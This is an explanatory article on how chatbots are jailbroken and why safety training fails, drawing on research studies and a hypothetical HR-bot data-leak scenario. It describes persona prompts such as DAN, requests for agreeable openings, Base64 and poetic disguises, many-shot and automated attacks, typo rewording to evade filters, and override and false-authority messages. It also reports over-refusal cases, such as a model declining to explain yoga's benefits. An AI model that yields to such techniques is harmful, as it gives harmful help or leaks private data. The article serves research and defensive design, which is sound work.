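To find out how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They picked five prompts from each of the eleven largest clusters and asked every question five times with every prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the specific question. If the question was how to build a network of hijacked computers, for example, a general description of such networks counted as a failure. As a control, they asked the same questions without a jailbreak.

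| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

Five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Some little-known prompts were as effective on GPT-3.5, where 16 of the 129 that the researchers sampled from the smaller clusters also had success rates above 95 per cent.

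The jailbreak results should be compared with the control, in which GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of the "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. The rate was this high because the list included political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which the policy restricted but the model gave freely. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the share of questions it answered from 96.7 to 89.6 per cent. One prompt, for example, cast the model as a character with a single, sexual purpose, and in that role it declined to write campaign emails. Questions about illegal activity are a fairer test. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 per cent of these when asked directly, 51.7 per cent with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

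Yu and colleagues ran a similar test and got much lower numbers. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts, many from the same sites, and combined them with questions from a set of 161 they had written. Depending on the type of prompt, 20 to 29 per cent of the replies from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were something other than a refusal. Counting every such reply as a success is a looser standard than Shen's, so the rates should have been higher. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap, since Yu's list had none on lobbying or legal advice, but Shen's average was over 50 per cent even on illegal activity. Yu and colleagues also found GPT-4 clearly harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5, while Shen and colleagues did not. A success rate for "jailbreaks in general" is therefore of little use, because it depends heavily on which prompts and questions the researchers chose.

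The two studies agree more closely on prompt length. Users tended to write longer prompts over time, but Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and success, which could have been due to chance. Yu and colleagues had enough data to rule out chance, but the correlation they found was only slightly stronger, so lengthening a prompt helped a little at most.

Shen and colleagues then tested the old prompts on newer versions of GPT-3.5, which gave much better evidence of patching than the Reddit users had. The average success rate was 68.5 per cent on the March 2023 version and 67.1 per cent on the June version, but it fell to 10.3 per cent on the November version. Even the best prompt from the large clusters then worked only 47.7 per cent of the time. Without a jailbreak, the model answered the forbidden questions as often as before. But it now refused even to add one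 and one if the sum came inside a jailbreak that had stopped working. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, and their experiment suggests that it responded mainly to the wording of the prompt rather than to the question.

A safeguard that recognises particular wording can be evaded by rewording the prompt. When the researchers put random typing errors into a tenth of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose to 85.7 per cent. The average prompt recovered much less, never exceeding 39 per cent under any rewriting method they tried. OpenAI had stopped most of the old prompts, but someone who began with a good one could usually get past the model's new defence in fewer than ten attempts.

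### Ninety-two people and a fake news story

Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had chosen to share, many of which were already known to work. Yu and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could write their own. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, half of whom rated themselves as knowing little about jailbreaking. All of them tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

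Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Asking it to override its restrictions, another common approach, also failed. Many novices then came up with role plays and ways to disguise the request without having seen an example. Some claimed that they needed the story to protect people, and everyone who did got at least one detailed answer. The self-described experts mostly imitated existing prompts, and some borrowed the name DAN. They succeeded more often and in more ways than the novices, some of whom never succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

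Afterwards, the researchers had a second language model repeatedly rewrite 766 of the participants' failed prompts, and 729 of them worked within 100 rounds. The experiment shows that in 2023 a person could jailbreak a popular chatbot without copying anything from Reddit. It does not show that a beginner could have got weapons instructions, because most people would consider a fake news story a mild request, and GPT-3.5 was not the strongest model available even then.

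### Why people did it

Many jailbreakers said they did it for fun. Albert compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game. SessionGloomy called jailbreaking something like a hobby and wanted to see how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, placed jailbreakers in a tradition that goes back to the phone hackers of the 1950s.

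Others objected that ChatGPT refused too much. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, thought OpenAI was right to have filters but had made ChatGPT too restrictive. Walker said the restrictions blocked material that probably should have been allowed, and SessionGloomy called jailbreaking a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agreed. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not worked out how to give them enough control over it, and that they would have less need to as OpenAI solved this.

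The maker of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose ChatGPT's political biases. Vice's reporters answered that what he called bias was largely moderation meant to keep the model from repeating the prejudices in its training text. Persona prompts are also a bad way to expose bias, because a user who orders the model to play an outrageous character has already specified the sort of answer it should give, and learns little about its political leanings without the prompt. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a persona prompt to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had resisted doing, but the prediction was wrong.

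Pero cites the security firm Check Point, which found would-be criminals using a fairly simple script to get round OpenAI's moderation and produce phishing scams and malware. People like this seldom give interviews, so the press coverage of 2023 probably makes jailbreaking look more playful than it was. Altman's remedy would not help with them, since no provider intends to give users that kind of control. OpenAI said at the time that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models but would warn, suspend or ban those who kept breaking its policies.

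### After DAN

The original DAN prompt and its close variants stopped circulating after October 2023, at least on the sites that Shen and colleagues followed. In an undated guide, Digital Trends looked for a version that still worked and found none. People kept using the name for entertainment, and in March 2024 TikTok users were posting videos of themselves flirting with "Dan" through ChatGPT's voice feature.

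Neither Shen's group nor Yu's tested a model released after 2023, so their success rates should not be read as estimates for the chatbots of 2026. The Verge reported in 2026 that jailbreakers had since shifted towards conversational persuasion, in which they work on a model over the course of a conversation instead of pasting in a ready-made script. One of Yu's participants had suggested something similar, starting with a harmless request and moving step by step towards the forbidden one. When the researchers tried this briefly, the model began refusing halfway through.

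In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker also known as Pliny the Prompter, claimed to have a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets chatbots to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. He withheld it, which may have been responsible but leaves outsiders unable to test the claim. The word "universal" is also imprecise. Yu and colleagues used it for four prompts that got past refusals more than half the time, on average, across three models and all the question types they tested. Judging Pliny's claim would require knowing which models he tried, what he asked them and how often they answered.

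## Why safety training gives way to wording

The people who wrote persona prompts worked mostly by trial and error and seldom knew why a prompt worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons, both related to how providers train their models. Other researchers have since studied which tokens safety training changes and what happens inside a model before it refuses. These explanations overlap, and none accounts for every attack.

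### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A provider trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives.

DAN is one of their examples. Its many rules about how to play the character exploit the training to follow instructions. It also asks for answers that begin with the character's name. In most text, the words after a character's name are in that character's voice, so an apology on OpenAI's behalf would be out of place. The explanation also fits Yu's finding that the AIM persona worked far less often without its ban on refusing.

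Their other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples, so it can understand some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to answer questions written in it. Its safety training probably included few or no such questions, though Wei and colleagues had to infer this because the model is proprietary.

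To test both ideas, the researchers tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models, so the providers could already have trained against them. They labelled the replies by hand and counted a reply as a success if it addressed the forbidden request, whether or not its content was correct.

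| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Banning the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| AIM persona | 75% | 0% |
| Broadest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The controls are more informative. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to open with a neutral greeting instead of an agreeable phrase, the number of successes fell from seven requests to two. When they reversed the ban on refusing to encourage apologies, it fell from eight to none. The control prompts kept the same general form, which suggests that the parts identified by the theory caused the successes.

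The three strongest attacks also worked on requests beyond the original 32. Wei and colleagues then tried them on 317 new requests, all of which GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked directly. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96 per cent of these requests with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude.

### Why the opening words matter most

Asking for an agreeable opening sounds like a trivial trick. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why it can work. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it:

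P(answer | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model without safety training begins a harmful answer with "Sure" half the time, and each of the next four tokens then has a probability of 0.9. The five-token answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. If safety training lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.001 but doesn't change the others, the probability of the full answer falls to about 0.00066, and the model looks safe. But if some wording gets the model to start with "Sure" anyway, the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, the same as before safety training.

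Deeper training would also lower the probabilities of the four later tokens. If each were 0.1, the rest of the answer would have a probability of only 0.0001, even after the agreeable opening.

Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, 330 harmful requests, and 96 per cent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers started its replies with a short refusal, that rate fell to 2.1 per cent. Even a model without safety training will usually finish a refusal once it has started one, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by changing the opening.

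They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far safety training had changed the model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer. If the trained model gives each possible next token v a probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

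When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time. With 40 tokens supplied, it did so 57.0 per cent of the time. Someone with only a text box normally cannot write the start of the model's reply, but can ask for a particular opening or look for wording that makes the model likely to begin that way.

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write model answers for a chatbot don't naturally write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. Later training scores the model's own replies, but once these reliably begin with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise.

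Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training makes large corrections where the model's predictions are poor and small ones where they are good. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it fairly well, so most of the correction goes into the opening. They proved this for an idealised model that is almost certain of every later token. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which supports a weaker version of the argument. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early tokens receive a training signal from the whole answer because they influence every later prediction.

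Protecting the opening of a reply is also not enough. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, because the model tends to continue from the most recent text.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but this shallowness comes from common training methods, and other methods can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. The average rose from 3.3 under a baseline method to 9.0 under a new one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, unsafe tokens were about 27 times less likely under the baseline than in an unaligned model, and about 8,000 times less likely under the new method. So even the baseline had some effect well past the opening of the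 answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports large changes throughout the reasoning and the final answer.

### The refusal direction

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from layer to layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the markers that follow the user's message and took the difference between the two averages:

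r = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the two groups. In real models, each list has thousands of numbers, but the subtraction is the same. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researchers picked the layer and position where this direction had the clearest effect on refusals.

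Removing this direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A chatbot's user cannot edit its activations, but the finding suggests that a jailbreak prompt may only need to weaken one signal inside the model rather than defeat many separate safeguards. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their result might not hold for proprietary or much larger models, and that the direction might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal itself.

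Later work showed that there is more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that controlled refusal instead of computing one from averages. They found several that worked independently of each other, as well as cones in which every direction controlled refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined what the direction represents. In three open models, the activations at the end of the user's instruction mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the markers after it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In one test, they asked the models whether a question about how to kill the lights in a room could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction pushed the models towards answering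 yes, but they still answered no when the refusal direction was strengthened. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal, so the model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of vague questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds clearly differed, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the categories unrelated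 to safety.

The original finding still holds in a narrower form. Adjusting one direction is enough to make safety refusals more or less frequent in the models tested, but that direction does not contain everything a model has learned about refusing. Researchers still use the difference of averages. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to study how multiple-choice formats affect refusals.

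### Role-play and disguise

Role-play relies mostly on competing objectives, and providers can train models to refuse familiar versions of it. In Wei's test, the AIM role-play prompt succeeded on 97 per cent of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75 per cent with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. That training was imprecise, since Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same prompts, and it did not stop the Base64 attack.

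Fictional framing has kept working for longer than the well-known personas. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that 40 harmful requests framed as tales succeeded 94 per cent of the time on both Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. These prompts also changed the style of the request and gave the model a structured task, so their success cannot be attributed to the fictional frame alone.

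Disguising a request relies on mismatched generalisation, and it works only if the model can decode the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 per cent of Wei's requests in Base64, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the question. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered 34 per cent. Translating a request into a language with little training text can create a similar mismatch. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, notes that researchers first demonstrated the refusal direction only in English, so that result alone could not show how well refusal carries over to other languages.

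Rewriting a request as a poem changes its style but keeps it readable. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that expressed harmful requests through metaphor. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine providers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the poems succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

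To check that the result did not depend on their own skill as poets, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. The verse requests succeeded about 43 per cent of the time. It is less clear how much the verse raised the success rate, because the paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 18 times the rate for the prose versions, while its introduction gives up to three times.

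The scores should also be read with some caution. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. All three were among the 25 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the converted poems. Human raters agreed strongly with the judges on a sample of 600 replies, which makes serious bias less likely. But a reply could count as unsafe just for engaging willingly with the request, so the 62 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of poems that obtained usable instructions.

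The results show that, in late 2025, many leading models could fail to refuse a harmful request written in an unusual style. Metaphor may not be essential. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports that folktales work slightly better than poems and that several changes of style combine to weaken refusal.

### Long conversations and long prompts

In gradual escalation, a user starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns. This probably works because the model tends to stay consistent with the text so far. Each answer becomes part of that text, and a request that would look alarming by itself may be a small step from the previous one. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this tendency within single replies, so extending it to whole conversations is an inference.

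The effect is not automatic. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that their model began refusing halfway through. By 2025, Bisconti and colleagues counted multi-turn conversations among the methods that newer jailbreaks relied on as models became more resistant. Cisco has tested multi-turn attacks directly, and its figures matter most for judging a jailbreak's severity.

Many-shot jailbreaking applies similar pressure in one long prompt. The prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the real request. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without further training. A user relies on the same ability when they give a model twenty translated sentences and a twenty-first to translate.

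*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) found that its effectiveness followed a power law, up to hundreds of examples. If P is the probability that the model gives to a harmful reply and n is the number of examples, the relationship is roughly:

−ln P = C × n^(−α)

The constants C and α depend on the model and the task. If C is 8 and α is 0.5, then with four examples the right-hand side is 4 and P is about 2 per cent. P rises to about 37 per cent with 64 examples and 61 per cent with 256, so a safety test that used only a few examples would miss most of the danger.

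Harmless tasks followed similar power laws, which is a problem for providers because they want models to learn from examples. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, writes that further safety training increased the number of examples an attacker needed but left the scaling law the same. In the invented case, if C doubled to 16, an attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Changing the prompt before the model processed it worked better and, in one case, cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

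The pattern has held up fairly well since. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B. But *PANDAS* (2025), which tested models of about that size, found that more examples did not consistently make the attack more effective. The paper suggests that small models may be worse at using very long inputs, or that some providers may have trained against prompts with a particular number of examples.

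### Automated search

Software can search for jailbreaks much faster than people can. In one method, a program adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps adjusting it to make the chatbot more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The final string usually looks like nonsense. This method succeeded on 36.5 per cent of Qi's 330 requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Arditi and colleagues examined one such string in a small Qwen model. Adding it to 128 harmful requests reduced the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left the signal high. The parts of the model that normally produced the signal from the request drew on the added string instead. This is a plausible mechanism, but they studied only one string in one model.

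Another approach is to try many variations of a request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that −log(success rate) over a set of requests followed a power law, aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts. This resembles the many-shot formula, but each attempt is a new conversation, so the model can't learn from earlier ones.

The power law seems odd at first sight because, for a single request with a fixed chance of success, the probability of failing every time should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that the power law also appears when models make repeated attempts at mathematical problems.

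A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce the slower pattern. If one request succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts and another on 0.1 per cent, then after 100 attempts the first has almost certainly succeeded, the second has about a 10 per cent chance of having done so, and the average success rate is 55 per cent. After 1,000 attempts the average is only 82 per cent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested 10,000 variations of each request and found that the power law held for the set as a whole until only the hardest request remained, after which the failure rate fell exponentially. A power law fitted to a small test set can therefore predict poorly what a persistent attacker will achieve.

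### How well the explanations hold up

Wei's two categories are flexible enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. The research on poems and tales, for example, classes poetry as mismatched generalisation and tales as competing objectives, but says both mechanisms probably operate at once. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two categories a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still not well enough understood.

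The success of combined attacks could support either explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists separately, on the theory that the combination falls outside its safety training. But a combined prompt may also contain more instructions that conflict with refusing.

The lack of safety training on encoded questions doesn't fully explain why Base64 jailbreaks work. With GPT-4, encoding only the question worked on three of Wei's 32 requests, compared with 11 when the answer was in Base64 too. The form of the reply therefore also mattered. Shallow alignment helps explain this, because safety training had mainly taught the model to begin a refusal in ordinary words.

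The most direct test supports the theory of shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. On the same set of requests, the success rate of automatically generated strings fell less, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Shallow training was clearly part of the weakness those strings exploited, but about half of their successes remained after the further training. The theory also does not predict which wording will produce an agreeable opening.

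Zhao and colleagues distinguish a model's harmfulness signal from its refusal signal, which offers a way to tell Wei's explanations apart. If objectives compete, the harmfulness signal should persist while the refusal signal weakens. If safety training has failed to generalise to disguised requests, the harmfulness signal itself may be weak. Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern in some jailbreaks. Measuring both signals on poems and encoded requests would be more useful than compiling another list of prompts by category.

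Many-shot attacks loosely fit the idea of competing objectives, since the model's training to continue a pattern conflicts with its training to refuse. But Wei's account doesn't predict a power law. Ordinary probability explains much of why repeated attempts succeed, though it doesn't explain why models are so much harder to jailbreak on some requests than on others.

### Larger models and reasoning models

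Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem. A larger model still has conflicting objectives, and each new ability, such as reading Base64, gives safety training more to cover. Some later results support this. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that automated strings succeeded 33.44 per cent of the time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55.31 per cent on one with 32 billion. OpenAI's GPT models showed less of this effect, which the study attributes to stronger safety training. Many-shot attacks also tended to work better on larger models. Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* suggests that this is because larger models learn better from examples.

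*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It tested language models' attempts to jailbreak other language models in over 600 pairings. In more than 150 of these, the targets were leading proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Success depended on the gap in general ability between attacker and target, so the same attacker did worse against stronger targets. Four early Llama models resisted better than their abilities would predict. The study forecasts that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve, but it represents a human by a single fixed score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, whereas a real attacker can use a newer model to help.

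These results are compatible if different attacks depend on different abilities. A stronger model may be better at recognising manipulation, which helps it resist an attacker who tries to argue it into complying. It may also be better at reading codes and learning from long prompts, which makes it more vulnerable to attacks that rely on those abilities. Whether larger models are safer therefore depends on the attack and the safety training.

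When an attack succeeds, a stronger model usually gives the attacker better answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models. Complicated jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable one, lost only 7.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

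## An employee, an HR bot and the payroll

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that would be harmful from almost anyone, but it does not cover who at a particular company may see whose salary, since the model's provider has no access to the company's records. The developer has to enforce these access rules, and some ways of doing so fail as soon as a user gets the model to break them.

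Suppose a firm of 400 people runs an internal HR bot that answers questions about holidays, sick leave and pay. Nadia earns 54,000 a year in a two-person design team with Tom. She asks the bot what Tom earns, and it replies that it cannot discuss colleagues' pay. She tries again, saying she is reviewing salaries for the HR director. When that fails, she tells the bot that its confidentiality rules no longer apply. Her second and third messages are direct prompt injection, while the first is an ordinary question.

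This case is an illustration, as no public report appears to exist of an employee using prompt injection to get payroll data out of an HR bot. The closest match is *Exercise 01 Avocet* (2026), a training exercise with a deliberately vulnerable HR assistant. The trainee logs in as an ordinary employee and tries to get a colleague's salary and disciplinary record. In the assistant's normal mode, software checks the trainee's role before returning any data. In AI mode, the assistant skips this check and relies entirely on its system prompt. According to the exercise sheet, a plain request and a well-known order to ignore instructions should both fail on modern models, but a claim to be doing HR work succeeds.

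The sheet gives no success rates, so it explains how such a leak could happen but not how often. The lack of public cases is not very reassuring, because a firm that discovers a leak has little reason to publicise it and the employee has even less.

### Four ways to build the bot

Whether Nadia can get Tom's salary depends mostly on how the developer connected the bot to the payroll. The four versions below could use the same model and refuse her first question in the same polite words.

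| Build | Pay data that reaches the model | What Nadia can get if the model complies fully |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries in the system prompt | All 400 salaries, in every conversation | All 400 salaries |
| Payroll files in a shared retrieval index | Passages that match her question | Tom's salary, and any others in those passages |
| Lookup with the bot's own access | Any record the model requests | Any record she names |
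| Lookup with Nadia's access | Only records that Nadia may see | Nothing about Tom |

In the simplest design, the developer pastes the salary list into the system prompt and tells the model not to reveal it. At about 15 tokens a line, the list takes up 6,000 tokens, and the software sends it with every question, even ones about parental leave. Tom's salary is therefore in the model's input before Nadia types anything. If the model stops following that instruction, it can copy out the whole list, which is a case of system prompt extraction.

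People with no special training can often get a secret out of a bot like this. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) summarises a study by Immersive Labs, a security training company, in which 88 per cent of participants tricked a chatbot into revealing sensitive information. The participants played a game with increasingly difficult levels, and beating one level was enough to be counted as a success. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people could trick a well-defended HR bot, but it shows that the easy levels required little skill.

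With a shared retrieval index, the payroll files are in the same document store as the staff handbook. The software divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts Nadia's question in the same way, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If she asks what Tom earns, a good search finds the payroll passage that names him, and the software adds it to the model's input before the model replies. The model may still refuse to answer, but the salary is already in its input, and the software fetches the passage again each time she retries.

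*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, cites a study that measured how easily such stores leak. In that study, *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), researchers attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT and got every one to reveal text from its documents within two queries. From one that held a 77,000-word book, they recovered 41 per cent of the text word for word with 100 queries. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the weakness is in the design of the store, because the search that feeds the model does not account for who is asking.

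The third option is a tool that takes an employee's name and returns that person's pay record. The payroll system recognises only the bot's own account, which can read all 400 records. This is better in one respect, because a model that refuses Nadia never calls the tool, so Tom's salary never enters the sequence. But if her claim about the HR director works, the model requests Tom's record and the payroll system returns it, because the bot's account is allowed to read it. The payroll log will show that the bot read Tom's record, but not that Nadia asked for it, unless the developer also recorded who was chatting at the time.

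In the last build, the same tool runs with Nadia's identity. When she signs in, the company's login system issues a signed credential, and the software attaches it to every lookup. If she tricks the model into requesting Tom's record, the payroll system checks the credential, finds that Nadia may read only her own record, and returns nothing. The model therefore cannot leak Tom's real salary, though it may make one up.

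Checking the user's identity works only if ordinary software supplies it. In the Avocet exercise, the lookup function accepts the colleague's name and the asking user's name and role, but ignores the user's details. Checking those details would stop the leak if they came from the login system. If the model filled them in, Nadia could get it to enter the HR director's name, and the check would pass.

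### The confused deputy

The HR bot, which has its own access to payroll, is what security engineers call a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. A compiler turns a programmer's code into a program that the computer can run. This one had permission to write to the system directory where it recorded usage statistics, and that directory also held the company's billing file.

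Customers could tell the compiler which file to write its debugging output to, and one of them chose the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and those of the customer running it. It had no way to indicate which of these it was using when it opened a file. He proposed that users pass the compiler a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The customer could not have passed a capability for the billing file, because he did not have one.

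Nadia has permission to message the bot, and the bot has permission to read the payroll. A payroll system that checks only the bot's permission has the same flaw as Hardy's operating system. Attaching Nadia's credential to the lookup works roughly like a capability, because the request then carries her authority instead of the bot's.

Hardy's customer did not have to manipulate the compiler, so making a model much harder to manipulate would not fully solve the problem. The HR bot's flaw is also harder to detect than the compiler's, which would have shown up the first time anyone tested it with the name of a protected file. The bot usually refuses forbidden questions, so a developer who tries ten and gets ten refusals may wrongly conclude that the system has an access check.

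### A penetration test on employee data

The closest real case comes from a penetration test, in which security researchers attack a system with its owner's permission. *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a test for the security company Synack. Pandya found a login page and got in by typing "admin" as the username. Any other string of characters also worked.

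Pandya found a chatbot behind the login page. He asked what it could do, and it replied that it could query employee data and run SQL, the standard language for database commands. It told him that the organisation had 73 departments. He then typed his own database query, and the chatbot ran it. At his request, it also listed the database's tables, including one of people, and he copied ten rows from that table as proof. After reporting the problem, he found that the chatbot's database access also let him list and read files on the server.

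The missing login check was an ordinary web security fault that would have been serious even on a site with no chatbot. The chatbot added to the problem by running whatever query a user asked for, through a database account called "postgres". That is the default name of the administrator account in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. A working login would have kept strangers out, but any employee with a valid password could still have copied the same table.

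Pandya did not use a persona or claim any authority, and nothing in his account suggests that the developer had told the bot to refuse such queries. The case is therefore strong evidence that companies give chatbots far too much access to employee data, but it does not show how well a system prompt resists attack. Pandya does not mention salaries.

### When a plain question is enough

Nadia's second and third messages are override attempts because she is trying to change the developer's instruction to refuse. In oversharing, by contrast, the bot reveals restricted information in reply to a plain question, and the person asking may not know it was restricted.

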